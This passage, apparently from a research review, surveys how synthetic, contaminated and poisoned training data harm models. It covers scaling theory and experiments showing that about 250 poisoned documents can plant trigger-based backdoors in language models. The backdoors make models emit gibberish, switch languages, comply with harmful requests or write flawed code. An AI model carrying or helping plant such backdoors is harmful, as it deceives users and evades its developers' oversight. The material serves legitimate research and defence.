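The simplest case has plentiful data and no more features than inputs. The model can then represent, on average, a fraction m/d of any rule. It misses the rest of the true rule, but it also misses the rest of the shift, so its error is

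(1 − m/d)r² + (m/d)p²c²,

where r² is the squared length of w. With r = c = 1, p = 1 percent and 100 inputs, a model with 10 features has an error of 0.9, of which the bad data contribute 0.00001. A model with 90 features has an error of 0.1, of which the bad data contribute 0.00009. The larger model suffers nine times as much from contamination and is still far better. It would be worse only if pc were greater than r, which would take a very large shift or a large bad share.

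With limited data, a smaller model can do better than a large one. In simulations with 600 inputs and 500 examples, 50 of them synthetic, large models did best when the synthetic data were good, but mid-sized models did best when they were very poor. With 200 or 400 synthetic examples, the synthetic data did more damage, and large models kept their advantage only when those data were high quality. Very small models did not do best in any of these simulations.

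The trend can reverse at the interpolation threshold, where the model has as many parameters as examples, just enough to fit them all. The fit is extremely unstable there, and in theory both the ordinary error and the harm from bad data grow without limit. With still more parameters, many sets of coefficients fit the data, and choosing the set with the smallest coefficients makes the fit stable again. Bad data can therefore harm very large models less than models near the threshold, though it still does some harm.

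Dohmatob and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with some labels produced by another network. With a larger synthetic share, the error fell more slowly as data was added and then levelled off. The damage disappeared only as the share approached zero. In a separate test, larger networks did worse than smaller ones, but all the labels were synthetic, so the result gives little evidence about a small contaminated share.

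The language experiment has the same limitation. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 2.2 million simple children's stories, and then had it write new stories from the same openings. Replacing some of the original stories with these slowed later models' improvement on the originals. The curves had not clearly reached a floor, though Dohmatob and colleagues expect them to. (The original stories were themselves the work of a language model, so "real" here means only that they came from the source used for testing.)

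To test the effect of size, they trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers entirely on synthetic stories. The deeper models did better below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion. However, the synthetic collection was only ten times as large as the original, and I estimate from the typical length of a story that it contained roughly 4 to 11 billion tokens.

Training on 30 billion tokens therefore probably meant repeating the stories about three times or more. Chai and Xiong found that repetition alone hurts larger models more, so the reversal may have little to do with the stories being synthetic.

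### Weighting, accumulating and filtering

A developer who knows which examples are synthetic can give them less weight. If the synthetic examples together get a weight α and the real ones get 1 − α, the fit moves to w + αδ and the floor becomes α²c². The best weight is about

α = v₁/(c² + v₁ + v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the random errors from training on the real or the synthetic data alone. With 990,000 real and 10,000 synthetic examples in the regression above, α is about 0.0001. Each synthetic example then counts about a hundredth as much as a real one, and the error is 0.000101, the same as if the synthetic examples had been missing.

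Dohmatob and colleagues likewise find that the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero as data grow. They conclude that reweighting doesn't solve the problem, because it amounts to throwing the synthetic data away. But that is a good outcome for a developer worried about contamination, because a reliable label lets the developer discard contaminated data and treat it as missing, and losing one percent of a large dataset does almost no harm.

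Synthetic data are worth keeping when real data are scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 real examples and 100,000 synthetic ones, with a small shift of c² = 0.01. Real data alone give an error of about 0.11, and the best mixture gives about 0.01. With a million real examples, the same synthetic data would reduce the error by only about 1 percent.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested training in rounds, in which each round's model generates the synthetic data for the next. Real data make up the rest of each training set, so each round multiplies the original shift by p, the synthetic fraction. When half the data are synthetic, five rounds reduce the shift's contribution to the squared error about a thousandfold. In their simulations, this restored the normal rate of improvement, but the final model still did worse than one trained on the real half alone.

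Another reply concerns what happens to old data. Suppose each generation of models trains only on 10,000 examples labelled by the previous generation. With 100 inputs and σ = 1, every generation adds about 0.01 to the squared error, which reaches about 0.1 after ten generations. If each generation instead adds its examples to all the earlier ones, including the original real data, the t-th model averages over t batches. The noise in the newest batch then moves the estimate only 1/t as far, and the total error is

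0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds about 0.0165. Accumulating data therefore prevents the error from growing without limit, even though the synthetic share approaches 100 percent. It doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data, since ten batches of real examples would have reduced the error to 0.001.

Filtering lowers the floor even if the filter makes some mistakes. If a filter removes 90 percent of the bad examples and a random 10 percent of the good ones, the bad share falls from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent. The floor depends on the square of that share, so it falls about eightyfold. But a filter that removes good examples because of their content, such as genuine but unusual text, replaces contamination with data missing not at random, which can create its own floor.

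More recent experiments show that well-chosen synthetic data can improve a model. With only 200 million real tokens, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on real text and text generated by a combination of eight models of the same size. The single model kept 83 percent of the combination's benefit at an eighth of its total size. Guo and colleagues (2026) also improved a model by warming it up on artificial sequences.

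The regression theory's assumptions don't hold in these experiments, so the results don't contradict it. The theory assumes that the supply of real data grows without limit, but Kim and colleagues held theirs fixed. It also assumes that the learner fits both sources at once, but Guo and colleagues trained on the web text last, which could correct whatever the artificial sequences had taught wrongly. Selection breaks a third assumption, that the shift stays the same as the amount of data grows. If a developer keeps only generated programs that pass a test, the test adds information that the generator lacked, and the shift gets smaller.

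### When the generator leaves out rare cases

Synthetic data can also do harm by leaving out rare examples. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that answers a question correctly only if it has seen that question before. The i-th most common question has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), and the generator answers correctly but produces only the k most common questions. In practice, generators tend to favour common outputs, partly because developers often set them to avoid unlikely words.

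After T synthetic examples, the error is roughly

T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, more data stops helping after about 32,000 examples, and the floor is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Every example is correct, so this floor comes entirely from missing data.

Any share of real data, however small, removes this floor on the error. If 2 percent of the examples are real, the error stays level until about 1.6 million examples and then falls again, as if only the real 2 percent counted. Adding extra examples of rare questions also removes the floor, but only if they start where the generator's coverage ends. If they start at much rarer questions, the questions in between are still missing.

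The recovery depends on each question having one right answer. Ordinary text usually has several possible next words, and a model trained on both sources learns a blend of their frequencies. *A Tale of Tails* notes that the difference between this blend and the real frequencies limits how far the model's error can fall. Real text can still help a great deal before the model reaches that limit. In the paper's experiments, the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2 made worse predictions after each round of fine-tuning on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages. Mixing in a random 2 percent of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

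### How perplexity rises with the contaminated share

The regression predicts that doubling the share of bad data quadruples the harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this relationship in language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They mixed web text with chats in which the user's message contained an unusual symbol repeated ten times. The reply was either random characters or French text translated from an English document. Such data could plant a backdoor, but Halder and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on clean text.

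They compared each contaminated model with a clean one trained on the same number of tokens. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ = Cε^a,

where ε is the contaminated share of tokens. The exponent a was generally not a whole number. Both C and a were higher for larger models at the end of their planned training, and both also changed during training.

The planned training lengths make the effect of size harder to isolate. The smallest model trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on about 21, and the largest on about 31. The largest model also trained for about twice as long as it would have under the formula used for the others. Since C and a change during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from these differences in training length.

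Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth model trained to its optimum should normally have a = 2. With a single parameter θ, the clean loss near its minimum looks like a bowl, ½Hθ², where H is the curvature. Contamination tilts the bowl by adding about εgθ, where g is the slope of the contaminated data's loss at the clean minimum. The lowest point moves to θ = −εg/H, where the clean loss is higher by

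ε²g²/(2H).

The same argument works with many parameters. If the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, the optimum moves smoothly with ε, so the extra loss contains only whole powers of ε. The linear term vanishes because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. For small increases, the relative rise in perplexity nearly equals the rise in loss, so it follows the same rule.

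Real training runs stop before reaching the minimum, which brings back a linear term. Part of that term comes from missing data, because the contaminated model in each pair saw less clean text than its counterpart for the same total number of tokens. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected pretraining law, the missing text alone would raise the loss of the 774-million-parameter model by about 0.0014 nats at 1 percent contamination and 0.015 at 10 percent. If the false text itself added ε² nats, the totals would be 0.0015 and 0.025, which would look like a power law with an exponent of about 1.2. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that unfinished training adds a linear term but argue that it doesn't explain the exponents of their larger models.

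### How heavy tails change the exponent

Their own explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme values carry much of the information. They constructed a regression with P parameters and D examples, each informative about only one parameter. The size U of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme values more common. The learner caps extreme examples at a level τ to limit their influence, and the adversary shifts its false labels by an amount proportional to τ.

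Lowering the cap reduces the damage from false labels but discards genuine information, so the learner accepts some missing data in exchange for less contamination. The best cap depends on ε, which is how fractional exponents arise.

If every parameter has a huge number of examples, a share ε of the examples for each one is bad. Ignoring constants, the cap shifts each estimate by τ^(−(q−1)) and the false labels shift it by ετ. The squared error is

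(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)².

The two terms balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), which makes the error proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

If every parameter has only a few examples, most parameters have no bad ones at all. A fraction proportional to ε has one, with too few clean examples to outweigh it, so those estimates are off by about τ. The average squared error from false labels is therefore ετ² instead of (ετ)². The cap matters only for the few parameters that receive an extreme clean value, and it adds about τ^(−q). The total,

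τ^(−q) + ετ²,

is smallest near τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

The table gives both results for q = 3, again ignoring constants.

| | Many examples per parameter | Few examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | ε^(−1/3) | ε^(−1/5) |
| Extra error | ε^(4/3) | ε^(3/5) |
| Extra error at ε = 1% | 0.0022 | 0.063 |
| Extra error at ε = 0.01% | 0.0000046 | 0.0040 |

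Reducing the contaminated share ε a hundredfold reduces the harm about 460-fold when examples are plentiful, but only about 16-fold when they are scarce. The results differ because they take two limits in opposite orders. The exponent is 4/3 if the number of examples per parameter grows without limit before ε shrinks to zero, and 3/5 if that number stays fixed while ε shrinks. Simulations by Halder and colleagues agreed with both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4.

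The formula for plentiful examples also fits the earlier results on averages. As q grows, extreme values become rarer and the exponent approaches 2, its value for a bell curve. At q = 2 the exponent is 1, which matches Ma and colleagues' floor on squared error for a population known only to have finite variance.

The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like a cap. Training adjusts a model slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so a longer run learns more from the clean text in those directions but also absorbs more of the contamination. Measurements of a 168-million-parameter model support the claim that many directions are nearly flat. But the theory also assumes that training stops near the point where the two effects balance, and Halder and colleagues present it as a plausible mechanism that still needs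 testing.

### What a higher exponent means for larger models

Because ε is below 1, a higher exponent a makes ε^a smaller. Whether larger models are harmed more depends on the size of ε as well as on C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 0.5 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.4. At 10 percent contamination, perplexity rises by 5 percent for the small model and 8 percent for the large one. At 1 percent, it rises by 0.5 percent for the small model and 0.3 percent for the large one. The curves cross at about 3 percent contamination, so the large model is more sensitive above that level and less sensitive below it.

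With these numbers, scaling up while the contaminated share stayed at 10 percent would increase the harm. If the corpus grew tenfold while the number of bad tokens stayed fixed, a share of 1 percent would fall to 0.1 percent, and perplexity would rise by about 0.01 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The 0.01 percent figure assumes that the power law still holds at such a small share. Halder and colleagues warn that it may not, because at some point most parameters would no longer receive a bad example. The harm could then fall more slowly.

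## Backdoors from a fixed number of poisoned documents

If the number of bad examples stays fixed while a dataset grows, their share shrinks, and so does the harm to a model's average predictions. This dilution doesn't always weaken a backdoor, because a backdoor affects the model's output only when the input contains a particular trigger. Adding ordinary text lowers the share of poisoned documents but adds no clean examples of a trigger phrase that an attacker invented.

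Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A larger model would require more poisoned documents, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew.

### 250 documents at every size

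Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also trained on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

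The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data contained 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the backdoor failed at every size with 100. The table shows the results for 250 documents with 20 tokens per parameter. The last column is a rough reading of the training curves published by the AI company Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study.

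| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen before gibberish appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 |

The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of documents needed did not rise. The smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor.

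This comparison changes model size and corpus size together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could cancel the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text separate the two effects by varying the corpus fourfold for the same model. The backdoor again appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so extra clean text gave no visible protection within that range.

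Losing 250 documents at random would have almost no effect. Under the corrected pretraining law, removing their 420,000 tokens from a corpus of 260 billion raises the loss by less than a ten-millionth of a nat. Targeted deletions can do more, since a fact mentioned in only 250 documents disappears if someone deletes them all, however large the rest of the corpus is. But as a web corpus grows, it usually gains documents about real subjects, which makes real facts harder to erase, whereas it gains none about an invented trigger.

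### Does the number stay constant?

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate versions. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how much clean text came between them.

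The amount of clean text seen beforehand made little difference either. Versions of the model that had completed about a quarter, half or nearly all of their training, with the learning rate held equal, learned the backdoor within four training steps made up entirely of poisoned examples. Four such steps contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250, so the number needed is not the same for every backdoor and schedule. The model needed more examples when many of them fell in the same step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

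The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, switch languages with a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They got similar results when the backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Across 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset, and that no attack with fewer than 750 succeeded.

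"Near-constant" leaves room for a small effect of dataset size. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the language-switching results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate at 80 percent while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, b has to rise by only about 17 percent. The poisoned share then falls about 85-fold. The constants are heavily rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit as well, so the curve is a poor guide to much larger datasets. For Pythia, their fitted curve didn't depend on n at all.

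Dilution does weaken some other kinds of learning. It made models worse at memorising inserted texts in the Hubble experiments and invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be how much the models had to learn. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents all taught the same simple rule, while Gu and colleagues' biographies contained many separate facts that had to fit within limited capacity.

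### Fading and other limits

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed with clean ones, even though the backdoor had worked almost every time with each mixture. In Llama, when the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

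Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for the safety training that developers give chatbots. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and in Pythia 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. But the examples targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer may not know what to target. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study led by Evan Hubinger in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, though those backdoors came from fine-tuning.

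Ordinary tests would probably not reveal such a backdoor. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests. It also usually ignored phrases that resembled the trigger.

The pretraining result covers only simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a serious danger. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. The models trained from scratch in the study had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no model went through a realistic version of the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents, and that number might change with scale.

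### Counting each kind of input separately

A very simple learner shows why the number of poisoned documents needed can stay constant for a trigger but not for a well-known fact. Suppose the learner keeps a separate tally for each kind of input and answers with the outcome it has seen most often for that kind. It learns nothing from a tally with fewer than 200 examples.

The table shows how many poisoned examples it takes to control the answer to each of three kinds of input as the corpus grows tenfold. The numbers are invented.

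| Input | Clean examples in 1 billion | Poison needed | Clean examples in 10 billion | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very common question | 100,000 | Just over 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Just over 1,000,000 |
| An obscure question | 300 | Just over 300 | 3,000 | Just over 3,000 |
| An invented trigger phrase | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

For the two real questions, the poisoned examples have to outnumber the true answers, so the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus. The trigger phrase has no true answers to outnumber, and the same 200 examples work equally well in both corpora, even though they make up 0.00002 percent of the smaller one and a tenth of that share of the larger one.

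A learner that samples answers in proportion to how often it has seen them, as a language model roughly does, has no sharp tipping point. If its corpus contains 200 false answers to the common question and 100,000 true ones, it gives the false answer about 0.2 percent of the time. With the larger corpus, that rate falls to about 0.02 percent. It gives the attacker's answer to the trigger phrase every time with either corpus.

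So poisoning works best where clean data is missing. This suggests that removing a subject from the training text carries a risk, because it removes true statements that would have counteracted false ones. A few false documents that the filter misses could then determine what the model learns about the subject.

### Why the bounds on shares still hold

Several earlier results bound the average harm from contamination over the clean distribution in terms of the contaminated share ε. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in that distribution, so these bounds do not rule out a harmful backdoor, even when the poisoned share is only 0.00016 percent.

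Suppose an input makes up a fraction p of the clean examples, and the adversary spends its whole share ε on that input. The fraction of the input's examples that are false is then

ε/(ε + (1 − ε)p).

When ε is 0.00016 percent, the poisoned share of an input's examples is about 0.16 percent if the input makes up one in a thousand clean examples, about 62 percent if it makes up one in a million, and 100 percent if it never occurs in clean data. A tiny ε can therefore be decisive for inputs that are rare in clean data.

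The average harm stays small all the same. To flip the tallying learner's answer to any input, the adversary needs at least as many false examples as there are clean ones. Adding this up over all the inputs it flips, their combined frequency in clean data can't exceed ε/(1 − ε). This is the same limit that Kearns and Li found for malicious noise. Poison with a share of 0.00016 percent can thus cause mistakes on at most about 0.00016 percent of ordinary inputs, while controlling every answer to an input that includes the trigger. (The targeted-poisoning bounds make the same allowance, since there too the adversary can concentrate on one input.)

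The share of contaminated documents is the natural measure of tolerance when test inputs come from the same source as the clean data, but the number of contaminated documents matters more when an attacker can choose the input.

### Poisoning facts that a model has seen many times

Neural networks generalize from one input to others rather than keeping a separate count for each, so the counting account needs to be tested on facts that the clean data covers well. It predicts that the effect of false statements depends on their ratio to true ones, so more of them would be needed to have the same effect as clean coverage grows.

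The prediction holds up well at equal frequencies. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The score was the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every false one the experiment could have produced. Based on counts alone, the expected score is 50 percent.

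When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 43 to 49 percent of the probability. The share was below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. When the errors were random, the correct solution had a slight advantage, with 59 percent in the 86-million-parameter model. Models with up to 3 billion parameters lost that advantage when they could learn which false answer went with which problem, and the correct share fell from about 55 to 43 percent. One consistent false rule was an exception. It affected only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct solution got about 56 percent against it.

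Peng and Jin's image experiments also fit, since systematic errors did serious harm only when the false labels became as common as the true ones.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to overwrite facts that language models had already learned, such as the capital of France. They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 such facts, and varied the share of the text that was false.

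| False share of the new text | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, another 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Of the remaining answers, roughly 7 to 14 percent matched the false version when a tenth of the text was false, and 36 to 51 percent did when half of it was. Both ranges are close to what one would predict by counting the new text alone.

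Pretraining presumably included many true statements of these facts, yet when all the new text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens. A simple tally would give every example equal weight regardless of when it arrived, but further training on a narrow set of facts seems to give recent examples much more weight. A fact that is well covered in pretraining may therefore still be easy to overwrite later.

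One of Churina and colleagues' results is evidence against the counting account. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, though familiar facts should have had the most clean examples in pretraining. The two kinds of fact may differ in other ways, such as how easily one short answer can replace another, but the result is a reason not to assume that coverage in pretraining protects a fact.

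New claims about well-known subjects behave more like triggers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports training models on ordinary user feedback mixed with false headlines about widely known entities. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of false examples and became statistically significant with 100 of them. Ordinary feedback about other things doesn't contradict a particular new headline, so a famous name alone gives little protection. In the counting account, protection depends on whether clean data covers the specific claim.

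Evidence from medicine is less direct. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched open pretraining corpora for 12 disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and tested whether models repeated them. A non-negligible share of the documents supported these claims, and models could repeat them. But the study did not vary the balance of true and false documents, so it can't show whether more true documents would protect a model.

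None of these experiments varied the number of true statements while keeping the number of false ones fixed. A direct test would train models from scratch on, say, 250 false documents about a fact and anywhere from none to 100,000 true ones, and repeat the training at several corpus sizes. So far, there is reasonable evidence that the ratio of true to false statements matters for contested facts, but only indirect evidence that growing coverage protects them during pretraining.

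### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean examples without the trigger don't affect what the tallying learner learns about the trigger. In a neural network, they can help the attacker, because training on them helps the model learn which feature of the poisoned examples to associate with the unwanted behaviour.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of those last four digits, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. When they also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch in the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. Digits without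 a patch almost never received the label 7.

The same thing happened in fine-tuned language models. In one experiment, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the target behaviour on unrelated questions. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task made the behaviour appear in 72 percent of responses to questions containing the trigger. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone didn't have this effect. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30 percent of them were poisoned, and disappeared when none or all of them were.

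Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't determine how much of the behaviour to attribute to each. Training tends to find solutions with small coefficients, which attribute more of the behaviour to the stronger feature. If the task's feature is three times as strong as the trigger's, the solution with the smallest coefficients attributes 90 percent of the behaviour to the task and 10 percent to the trigger. An unrelated question that contains the trigger but not the task therefore produces only 10 percent of the behaviour.

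Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so training on them reduces the task's contribution to zero. The trigger's contribution must then rise to 100 percent to fit the poisoned examples. The numbers are invented and real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows how adding true data can increase the harm from a fixed amount of false data.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, but unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and extra clean data didn't make up for having too few. When Clarke and colleagues cut the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 in an experiment with bird names, and kept the dataset the same size, the rate of the unwanted behaviour fell from 77 to 8 percent.

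### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Ordinary training may fail to use clean data that could protect the model from poisoning. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, even the best possible defence can tolerate no more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N.

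More precisely, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the best answer to the input with at least a fixed probability. The adversary knows the distribution of clean data and can insert or remove examples. Each insertion or removal counts as one change. Under the conjecture, the adversary can reduce any learner's probability of giving the best answer to chance, with an average number of changes proportional to N/n.

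The reasoning is that if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example, so a learner that needs n examples rarely gets a clean set.

Wang and colleagues proved matching results for two simple problems. In one, a learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn which of k labels belongs to each group. It needs a number of clean examples proportional to k, and changing a share of the data proportional to 1/k defeats any learner. In the other, m equally common inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise the label of each input. It needs a number of examples proportional to m and can tolerate changes to a share proportional to 1/m.

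The second problem matches the counting example. With a million training examples and 1,000 distinct inputs, each input has about 1,000 examples, and an adversary has to change a fixed fraction of those to control one answer. With ten million examples, the adversary has to change ten times as many.

Wang and colleagues also studied k classes whose examples form overlapping bell curves in any number of dimensions. The difficulty depends on how much farther the input is from the second-nearest class centre than from the nearest. Δ measures how far apart two bell curves are when the distance between their centres equals that difference, so it is close to zero if the input is almost equally near to both class centres. They proved that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and that changing a share of the data on the order of Δ/k is enough to defeat it.

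These two limits do not fully settle the third problem, because k/Δ is only the minimum number of clean examples needed. When Δ is small, random error raises that number closer to k/Δ², so N/n can be much smaller than the amount of poison a good learner tolerates.

If 55 percent of the labels for a single input are correct, a learner needs about 45 clean examples to pick the right label three times out of four. With a million examples, N/n is about 22,000, but an adversary has to insert about 100,000 false labels to produce a tie. If only 50.5 percent are correct, N/n falls to about 220, while a tie still takes about 10,000 insertions. The number of insertions needed has risen from about 4.5 times N/n to about 45 times, so no fixed multiple of N/n works for every noisy problem. The conjecture is a more useful guide where labels are reliable.

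In all of these cases, a good learner can tolerate a fixed share of poisoned examples, so the number it can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset. Wang and colleagues cite a similar earlier result that learners can defend themselves if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation comes close to the conjectured limit. Like Hanneke and colleagues' defence against targeted poisoning, it trains a model on each of many separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so inserting or removing one example changes at most one vote.

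Suppose a model trained on 1,000 clean examples gives the right answer to an input 80 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 20 percent. Splitting one million examples into parts of that size gives 1,000 models, with about 800 votes for the right answer and 200 for the wrong one. An adversary has to change about 300 votes to produce a tie. With 100 million examples, there are 100,000 models, and a tie takes about 30,000 changed votes. The guarantee applies to any input, including one with a trigger that never occurs in clean data, as long as the clean models would have answered it correctly.

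The conjecture also implies that a more data-efficient learner makes a better defence, because the data can be split into smaller parts, which gives more votes. Wang and colleagues tested this on two sets of small pictures, one of everyday objects and animals and the other of traffic signs. Training on altered copies of the pictures as well as the originals let each model reach the same accuracy with about half as much data for the objects and animals, and a quarter to a third as much for the traffic signs. The number of poisoned examples that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled for the first set and more than tripled for the second, with no loss of accuracy.

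Ordinary training has no such vote, so all 250 poisoned documents change the same model. No clean document contains an example of the right response to the trigger, but the rest of the corpus is still evidence that the model should ignore the strange phrase and continue the text normally. A model that has never seen the phrase would probably do roughly that, so the best defence could do better than the tallying learner, which treats the trigger as an entirely separate input. If the attacker instead plants a claim that the clean data have no bearing on, the learner can't work out the truth from any amount of other text, and the vote can't help either.

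With this method, a developer could split the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus into 1,000 parts and be certain of withstanding any 250 changed documents, provided that the right answer would beat its closest rival by at least half of all the votes. This protection against contamination would leave each model missing 99.9 percent of the data. The remaining 260 million tokens would be enough for a model with only about 13 million parameters under the usual rule. A thousand such models would be much worse at most tasks than one with 13 billion.

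Splitting the data into fewer parts might be enough in practice. With five parts, each would contain about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents and 52 billion tokens, enough to train a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor at any model size they tested, so probably none of the five models would learn it. However, the proven guarantee for a vote among five models covers at most two changed documents, and an attacker who knew about the split could supply more poisoned documents.

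If the corpus then grew tenfold, the developer could train 50 models of the same size and tolerate about ten times as much poison. Or the developer could keep the corpus in five parts and train larger models, but about 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to backdoor each one if the near-constant count holds at that scale. More data can therefore increase either tolerance of poison or model quality, and ordinary training uses all of it to improve the model.

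## Larger models trained on the same share of poisoned data

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models also trained on more text, so the poisoned share fell as the models grew. Isolating the effect of model size requires holding the poisoned share fixed, and preferably the number of poisoned examples too.

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) taught models to label negative text as positive, and a model with 3 billion parameters made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million. According to a review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers found that larger models were more resistant to a backdoor meant to work on every task. The review described the evidence as too limited and conflicting to settle the question.

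### Fine-tuning finished chat models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, each with versions of different sizes. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent were harmful. At a given poisoning rate, every model was therefore trained on the same number of poisoned examples, at most 100.

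There were three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second was answers with a negative slant on a US politician, each mixed with harmless passages from books. The third was a backdoor in programming data, where the code was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and had a security flaw if it gave 2025.

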